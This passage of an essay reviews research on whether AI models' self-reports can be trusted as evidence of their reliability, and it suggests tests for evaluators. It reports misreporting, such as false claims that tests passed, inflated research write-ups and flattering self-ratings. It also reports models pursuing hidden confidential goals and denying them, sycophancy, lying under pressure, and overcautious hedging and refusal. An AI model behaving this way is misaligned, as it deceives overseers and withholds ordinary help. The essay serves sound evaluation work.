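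He also points out that people learned to talk about their feelings from those who brought them up, but nobody dismisses all such talk for that reason. Šekrst agrees that people learn this language from others, but she thinks their reports are admissible because other evidence connects them to the states they describe. For example, people's reports change in regular ways as a stimulus becomes stronger or weaker. People's reports are much less trustworthy where that connection is missing. Šekrst cites Nisbett and Wilson (1977), who found that people confidently explain their own behaviour even when their explanations can't be tracking the real causes.

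A child might learn to say "I'm good at sums" from a teacher who marks her work or from grandparents who praise everything she does. Only the teacher's lesson depends on how well she does sums. Anthropic compares its role to a parent's, but adds that it has much greater influence over Claude than a parent has over a child. It also acknowledges a commercial incentive that might affect which traits it brings out in the model.

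Petruzella proposes that people give a system's claims and denials of inner states equal initial weight and ask what training might have produced each. He compares the usual practice of weighing them unequally to the treatment of false confessions, which people tend to believe even after the suspect withdraws them. An evaluator would make a similar mistake by believing every admission of unreliability and dismissing every assurance of reliability as marketing.

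Assurances and admissions of unreliability deserve equally close examination, but how much weight each should get depends on what the training encouraged. If a model has learned to give assurances whether or not it is reliable, they are nearly worthless as evidence, but the absence of one is still a warning. In the table, a missing assurance lowers the probability that the model is reliable from 0.70 to 0.54. If a developer rewards modesty instead, admissions lose their value.

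Petruzella also applies his approach to a passage in which Claude Opus 4.5 said that it seemed to care how a philosophical discussion went. The model wondered whether it was imitating human writers, whether training had given it real concerns, or whether the cause lay in its architecture. Petruzella thinks that simple explanations based on training do not obviously predict such specific self-questioning. In Claude's case, the self-questioning is weak evidence, because Anthropic's constitution encourages Claude to explore its own nature with curiosity and notes that Claude may be unsure whether its reports about itself are accurate. Training towards such a document could well produce the passage. Petruzella acknowledges that Claude also produced the analysis of the passage, so the analysis raises the same doubts.

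### A model's approval of its own training

A model that approves of the values its developer gave it is judging them by standards that the same training shaped. Training that instilled bad values could also have taught the model to approve of them. The model's approval may therefore be some evidence that training worked as the developer intended, but it is much weaker evidence that the developer chose good values.

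Anthropic wants Claude's approval of the constitution because it thinks values that Claude has examined and accepted will be more robust than merely imposed ones, which are brittle and may give way under pressure. This reason has little to do with the approval's value as evidence. Anthropic asks current Claude models for feedback on the constitution and says it wants to know if Claude disagrees after real reflection. Claude models also commented on drafts and in many cases wrote first drafts of passages.

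A model's feedback on a document it was trained on can be useful without being independent. If the model notices that two passages conflict, readers can confirm this by comparing them. Its general opinion that the document is wise is harder to use, because training on the document helped form that opinion.

Anthropic says in Claude's constitution that it does not want Claude's safety to depend on Claude accepting the document's reasoning, and it plans for the possibility that Claude will turn out less trustworthy than the document describes. It adds that trust in a person or system usually depends on insight into their intentions and abilities, through "direct checks or their track record or both". It also accepts that it may be restricting Claude in ways it would regret if it could better verify Claude's trustworthiness.

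Claude Mythos Preview endorsed the constitution far more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. Mythos Preview may hold the values more firmly, or it may just be more inclined to agree. An evaluator could test this by showing each model altered versions of the document, such as one that reverses a rule about honesty. If Mythos Preview endorsed those versions too, its endorsement would have little to do with the content. If it rejected them, that would show that it can recognise what its developer wants, but not that it acts accordingly.

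Specific remarks are more useful than a general yes. An online summary of Anthropic's system card quotes a response in which the model reported "something like an internal pull toward hedging and refusal" and agreed with the constitution that this is often a failure. An evaluator can test for that pull by counting how often the model refuses harmless requests or adds needless caveats. Even if the remark is accurate, the model may have learned from the constitution that such a tendency is common, so one accurate remark is only modest evidence of self-knowledge.

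### Finding out which kind of training took place

A developer's account of how it trained a model is a useful starting point for evaluators, especially if it describes what the graders could see. Suppose a model writes "all tests passed" at the end of a programming task. Graders who see only this message may reward it whether or not the model ran any tests, but if they also see the log, they can penalise a false claim. Evaluators still need to examine what training produced, because the developer's account describes how training was meant to work.

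Evaluators can adapt Šekrst's method when a developer has published the intermediate stages of a model. At each stage, they can measure how often the model vouches for its work on tasks it does well and on tasks it does badly. Suppose those rates start at 90 and 40 per cent. A stage that raises them to 99 and 98 has mostly taught the model to vouch for its work regardless of quality, while a stage that leaves the first at 90 and lowers the second to 10 has taught it to distinguish good work from bad. Developers of closed models could make the same measurements and publish the rates without releasing the models.

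An evaluator who has only the finished model can still look for kinds of tasks it does badly and ask whether it is reliable at them. Suppose the evaluator starts out thinking it equally likely that the model was trained to reassure regardless of the facts or that its self-reports were checked against the facts in training. Using the rates in the table, the probability that it learned to reassure regardless rises from 0.50 to 0.91 if the model calls itself reliable at a kind of task it does badly. A second such case raises the probability to 0.99, provided the two cases are independent.

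Rewording the question is a test that takes less work. Šekrst holds that a self-report is admissible as evidence only if it stays the same when the question is reworded, including when the prompt assumes the opposite. An evaluator might ask a model how good it is at chemistry, then ask again after stating that it is known to be poor at the subject. If the answer changes to match that statement, it depends on the prompt rather than on the model's ability. As with other consistency tests, a pass is usually weaker evidence than a failure.

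The evaluator can also change the facts and keep the question the same. Šekrst would accept a self-report whose wording came from training if researchers could show that it depended on an internal state they could identify independently. They would have to alter the state, keep the prompt fixed and see whether the report changed. The test is easier when the relevant fact lies outside the model, as it does for many statements about reliability. For example, an evaluator can disable the program that runs an agent's tests and see whether the agent still reports that they passed. Researchers could also train an open model on wrong answers to make it worse at chemistry, then see whether it still called itself good at the subject.

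Like training against the facts, these tests need tasks where someone can check the answer, and a model might learn to be careful only on those tasks. Its assurances could then have a likelihood ratio of 9 on programming problems with automatic tests but about 1 on legal advice or long research reports. An evaluator who relied on the model's programming record would then trust its assurances too much on the legal advice and reports, where answers are hardest to check directly.

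Evaluators can reduce this risk by using tasks that look impossible to check but whose answers they know. They might ask for a research report on a question that a team has answered in unpublished work, or hide a few known errors in a long set of documents and ask the model whether it has found them all. If the model vouches for bad work as rarely on these tasks as on programming problems, evaluators have some reason to rely on its assurances about other reports.

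## What experiments show about whether self-reports track the facts

A model's description of itself may match its behaviour because the model has some information about how it works, or only because the description fits most AI models. A description of the second kind would probably stay the same if further training made the model less reliable. Researchers have therefore tested where accurate self-reports come from, as well as how often models give them.

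### Two examples from Gemini

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model listed six steps, and in the last it claimed to have "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no means of doing. Some of the other steps could loosely describe how a model produces a poem, but Comșa and Shanahan think the account was most likely an imitation of human writers. They count a self-report as introspective only if it accurately describes something inside the model that helped cause the report.

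Their second example concerns temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Gemini Pro 1.0 could not look up this setting. At a low temperature, its output described its answers as consistent and correctly estimated that the temperature was low. At a high temperature, the same prompt produced text with odd grammar that denied the model had such a setting. Comșa and Shanahan accept the correct estimate as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the model's text, which led to the estimate.

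Song and colleagues (2025) object that introspection should require access to oneself that outsiders lack. Anyone who read the same text could have estimated the temperature. Whether or not an evaluator accepts that definition, a self-report that draws only on output the evaluator has also seen adds no new evidence, though it may save some reading.

### Learning to choose before learning to report

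Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, designed an experiment in which they knew what a model had learned and could check its reports. They call a self-report faithful if it matches the model's behaviour, and grounded if it arises from the same process as the behaviour. They use "introspection" only for reports that are both.

The researchers invented preferences for 100 characters, each choosing between products of one kind. Gregor Samsa, for example, was choosing between washing machines that differed in noise, price and three other respects. They gave each character five random weights between −100 and 100, which nobody could guess from common sense. Samsa might care a great deal about noise and hardly at all about price, or might even prefer a noisy machine.

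They then trained a version of Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters to choose on the characters' behalf. Each training example showed the model two products and which one the character would pick. The model never saw the weights and was never trained to describe them. In separate conversations, the researchers tested its choices and asked how heavily it had weighted each attribute. They also inferred from its choices the weights it was in effect applying.

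The model learned to choose well long before it could report accurately. In an early saved copy, the weights behind its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the characters' true weights (1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship), but the weights it stated had a correlation of only 0.25 with those behind its choices. In a later copy, the two figures were 0.92 and 0.83. More practice at choosing had made its reports accurate, although nobody rewarded accurate reports. When the researchers let the model reason before answering, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, though they tried this on only one training run.

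Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well but did not learn to report their preferences accurately. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the stated weights tended to run opposite to the ones behind their choices, and the researchers cannot explain why. Before this training, all but the smallest model had described their preferences better than chance. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that common sense was guiding both the choices and the reports at that stage.

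A language model processes text through a series of layers. To find out what had changed in the large model, the researchers switched off the trained material layer by layer. The later copy depended on layers five or six places earlier than the early copy did. They suspect a model has to store a preference early enough for the parts that put information into words to use it. In a 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers produced much more accurate reports than also training later ones.

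The researchers also looked for a sign of grounding that does not require anyone to read the reports. They trained the early and later copies a little further on one new character, and repeated this with different characters until they had 32 matched pairs. Both models in a pair chose well for the new character, but only the one built on the later copy reported its preferences accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each newly trained part contributed to choosing and to reporting, then calculated how similar the two patterns were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Similarity averaged 0.34 in the models that reported accurately and 0.08 in the others.

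The scores overlapped, so the method distinguishes groups of models better than individual ones. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the reported average and spread, a faithful model would be about 11 times as likely as an unfaithful one to score 0.34. An unfaithful model would be about four times as likely as a faithful one to score 0.08. All the faithful models came from the later copy, so some of the difference between the groups may come from longer training rather than faithfulness.

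An evaluator can infer from the experiment that a model may do a task well without being able to describe how it does it, and that training can change a model's behaviour before its self-reports change to match. The experiment is much weaker evidence about a model's statements of its own reliability. It tested simple preferences, mostly in one family of models, although a large Gemma 4 model also became an accurate reporter, without the delay. A model that learns to choose for Gregor Samsa is practising what it later describes, whereas answering chemistry questions gives a model no comparable practice at estimating how often its answers are right.

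### Noticing a change inside the model

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether models can tell when their computation has been altered. While each of eight open models worked on an ordinary test question, Ferrara changed some of its activations (the numbers it calculates at each layer) and asked it whether anything had changed. In matching runs, Ferrara asked this without changing anything.

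The yes-or-no answers carried essentially no information. The two models that Ferrara tested most heavily produced 11,216 usable pairs of runs, and their answers had an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. In a smaller test, one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B, answered in all 190 usable runs that nothing had changed. The other, Mistral-7B, answered in 95 per cent of the altered runs and 90 per cent of the unaltered ones that something had changed. That would be a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, and even this small difference almost disappeared in the larger test.

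Ferrara also asked the models how sure they were. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same answer, but its average confidence was 86 per cent in unaltered runs and 62 per cent in altered ones. Its confidence separated the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.647. An evaluator who recorded only this model's answers would have missed that difference. A second model, GLM-4-9B, scored 0.587 on a closely related measure, which Ferrara treats as only suggestive because these were the best two results out of eight. The other six models' confidence was uninformative.

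A simple classifier found the missing information in the models' activations, identifying altered runs with 96 per cent accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75 per cent in Mistral-7B. Ferrara also trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report such changes, and it was right in all 200 test runs. A model can therefore contain information that it has not learned to report, so an uninformative answer is not necessarily an attempt to hide anything.

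The largest model in the study had about 15 billion parameters, so these results may not hold for the leading models. Ferrara describes earlier work by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who inserted a concept into the activations of larger models. The models sometimes detected that something unusual had happened and occasionally named the concept, with no false alarms in 100 control runs. An artificial change to activations also differs from an ordinary mistake. A model that failed Ferrara's test could still accurately report that it is weak on dates, if it had learned this in training.

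### Ratings that change what they measure

Asking a model about its state can alter that state. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, studied this with ratings of mood and concentration rather than reliability. They had eight open models hold 100 conversations of ten turns each, and after each turn they asked for ratings from 0 to 9, such as how happy the model was. They compared each rating with the reading from a probe, which measures how closely a model's activations resemble those it has when writing, say, happily rather than sadly. They take no position on whether models feel anything.

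The ratings were at most weakly related to the probe readings taken before the question. Even in the cases with a clear positive relationship, those readings explained only 2 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Readings taken after the question, as the model began its answer, explained about 14 per cent in the cases where their relationship to the ratings was clear. Asking the question shifted the readings a lot, and so did asking an unrelated question about the length of the model's last response.

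The ratings were not specific either. In 23 of the 32 combinations of model and state that Martorell and Bianchi compared, the rating was more closely related to the probe for a different state than to the probe for its own state. A model's rating of itself was also related nearly as closely to its rating of the user as to its rating of "the assistant". But the ratings did carry some information, because pushing a model's activations towards a state usually moved the rating in the expected direction.

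If the same thing happens with confidence, a model's answer to "How sure were you?" may partly reflect the question. An evaluator can still use the stated confidence if they correct it against the model's record and always ask in the same way. Without a record, the evaluator cannot assume that the figure describes how the model arrived at its answer. Martorell and Bianchi tested models of up to 27 billion parameters, used one wording for each state, and gave the models no chance to reason before answering.

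### Descriptions of honesty and bias

Evaluators usually want to know how a model behaves, and models tend to describe their behaviour too favourably. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) compared how altruistic 24 models rated themselves with how often they made altruistic choices. The self-ratings averaged the equivalent of 77.5 per cent, while the rate of altruistic choices averaged 65.6 per cent. The size of the gap depends partly on how one converts ratings to percentages. Subtracting 12 points from every self-rating would not correct it, because models with the same self-rating can behave differently. Grok-4-fast and GPT-4.1-mini both rated themselves at 89 per cent, but their actual rates were 56 and 65 per cent.

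Differences between models' self-descriptions can be just as misleading. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared how nine models described their own manner with how people rated it. On every trait except verbosity, the self-descriptions were either unrelated to people's ratings or negatively correlated with them. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it the most guarded of the nine. With only nine models, the comparison could have missed a modest positive relationship.

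The most thorough study so far covers behavior that bears directly on trust, including demographic bias, lying under pressure and sycophancy, which here means abandoning a right answer because the user objects. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how twelve models behaved on nine such tests. Each test covered many situations, and each model predicted how often it would show the behavior in each one. For sycophancy, the situations were academic subjects. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give way in any subject, so its predictions don't help identify the subjects where it gives way most.

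Blandfort and Pawar also asked the models the same questions about capable AI agents in general. If a model has special knowledge of itself, its answers about itself should predict its behaviour better than its answers about AI agents do. The table shows the correlation between predicted and measured behaviour.

| Source of the prediction | Demographic bias | Sycophancy | Lying under pressure | Average of all nine tests |
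|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, given a description of the situation | −0.11 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Model asked about AI agents, given a description | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Model asked about itself, shown the test questions | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Model asked about AI agents, shown the test questions | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Measured behaviour of the other models | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.53 |

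Models made better predictions when they had seen the test questions, but on average the predictions were at least as good when the models were asked about AI agents in general as when they were asked about themselves. When the models had seen the questions, their answers about themselves correlated almost as strongly with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with their own (0.27). The best predictor of when a model would lie was when other models had lied, and evaluators can use it without asking the model anything.

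Self-reports of capability may have done poorly partly because largely the same academic subjects are hard for different models. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4 per cent of the reliable variation in their capability test was specific to one model. But in tests of whether agents follow a company's policies, as much as 97 per cent was specific to one model, and self-reports did no better.

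The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves rather than about AI agents in general was that their estimates were more favorable. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models that had only a description gave estimates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves. On the capability test, where a high score is good, they rated themselves higher. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned tests.

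The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Their self-reports were not detectably better than those of smaller models, although a small improvement is possible. If one of these models says it would not lie under pressure, an evaluator should treat this mainly as a slightly flattering prediction of how AI assistants in general would behave. Blandfort and Pawar cite other studies in which models' stated values predicted their behaviour in particular settings. Those studies did not check whether the stated values predicted behaviour better than a general prediction for any AI assistant would, so the agreement may not reflect self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar's own tests were public, and models that recognised them may have behaved better than they would elsewhere.

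### Training models to own up

Blandfort and Pawar tried to teach four models self-knowledge by training them on records of their own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the kinds of behaviour in the records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. The improvement did not extend broadly to other kinds of behaviour. When the models were shown their records without being trained on them, they predicted their own behaviour less well than Claude Sonnet 4 did from the same records, with an average correlation of 0.19 compared with 0.28.

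Training has been more successful at getting models to admit things they already have information about. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) wrote two short dialogues for each of 385 secondary-school-level factual questions and trained GPT-4.1 on all 770. The assistant answers the question correctly in one dialogue and wrongly in the other. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly.

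They then gave the model long tasks with tools or users, sometimes instructing it to pursue a second goal and keep that goal confidential. In one task, it had to book flights for conference visitors and secretly use only American Airlines, although this cost far more. Before the training, GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden goal when asked. Afterwards it admitted to nearly all of its hidden goals, and it falsely confessed in at most about 1 per cent of runs without one. Its score on a scale from 0 to 1, which penalises both missed and false admissions, rose from 0 to 0.98.

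This makes the model's denials useful as well as its admissions. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden goal. A denial from the untrained model leaves this at 10 per cent, because the model would deny it either way. The results would fit a trained model that admits to 97 per cent of hidden goals and falsely confesses 1 per cent of the time when it has none. A denial from that model lowers the probability to 0.3 per cent, and an admission raises it to 92 per cent.

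These figures apply to goals written in the model's instructions, which it could still read when it answered. Li and colleagues did not test whether the model would admit to a fault built in by training, where it would have no such text to read. The model also admitted only to what it had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded, and the training did not make it less likely to pursue the hidden goal. Questions about whether it had done harm worked less well, partly because some of the goals were not obviously harmful. Evaluators may therefore learn more by asking a model about specific instructions and actions than by asking whether it has been safe.

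Li and colleagues also trained the model to answer some questions wrongly, so that it would have errors to admit. A developer using this method would need to check that the model's accuracy had not suffered elsewhere.

### Models' accounts of their own research

Models can also overstate what they have achieved even when the result is easy to measure. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models tried to invent a new way of training AI. Their methods were compared with a recent technique, devised by people, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. The models being compared had not seen this technique. Despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempt achieved only 15 per cent of the human method's improvement. The models' write-ups nevertheless overstated their results.

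*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports a similar failure of judgement. Agents had six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the authors rejected both of the agents' papers. One recurring fault was misjudging how good research has to be to merit publication.

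An inflated write-up may come from poor judgement about research or from a lack of candour, and the two call for different precautions. To tell which is more likely, an evaluator could give the model the same results under another researcher's name. If it praises them just as much, it is probably a poor judge of research, and the evaluator should also have its reviews of other people's work checked. If it overrates only its own work, its reviews of others' work may still be useful. In either case, the evaluator can rely on the measured improvement instead of the model's description of it. Both studies were small and covered only one or two research problems each, so they do not provide a general rate of exaggeration.

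### Self-assessments in published evaluations

Martorell and Bianchi note that Anthropic has asked Claude models to rate their own sentiment on a numeric scale, as part of the welfare assessments in its 2026 system cards. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, these ratings correlated at most moderately with readings from emotion probes. The probe readings were taken after the question was asked, so even this correlation does not show that the ratings described the model's state before the question.

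OpenAI's test of coding reports compared each model's final message with what the model had done, so its results can help an evaluator estimate how often a similar report will be false. A self-rating published without such a comparison, like a count of how often a model endorses its constitution, is less useful because the evaluator can't use it to estimate a likelihood ratio.

Developers could make self-ratings easier to interpret by publishing some of the comparisons that Blandfort and Pawar used. For example, if a model rates its own honesty at 9 out of 10 but gives AI assistants in general an 8, and most rival models also rate themselves at 9, readers learn very little about that model. When nobody can measure the behaviour directly, Blandfort and Pawar recommend using measurements from a closely similar model or asking about AI agents in general, because either is as informative as a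 self-report and less biased.
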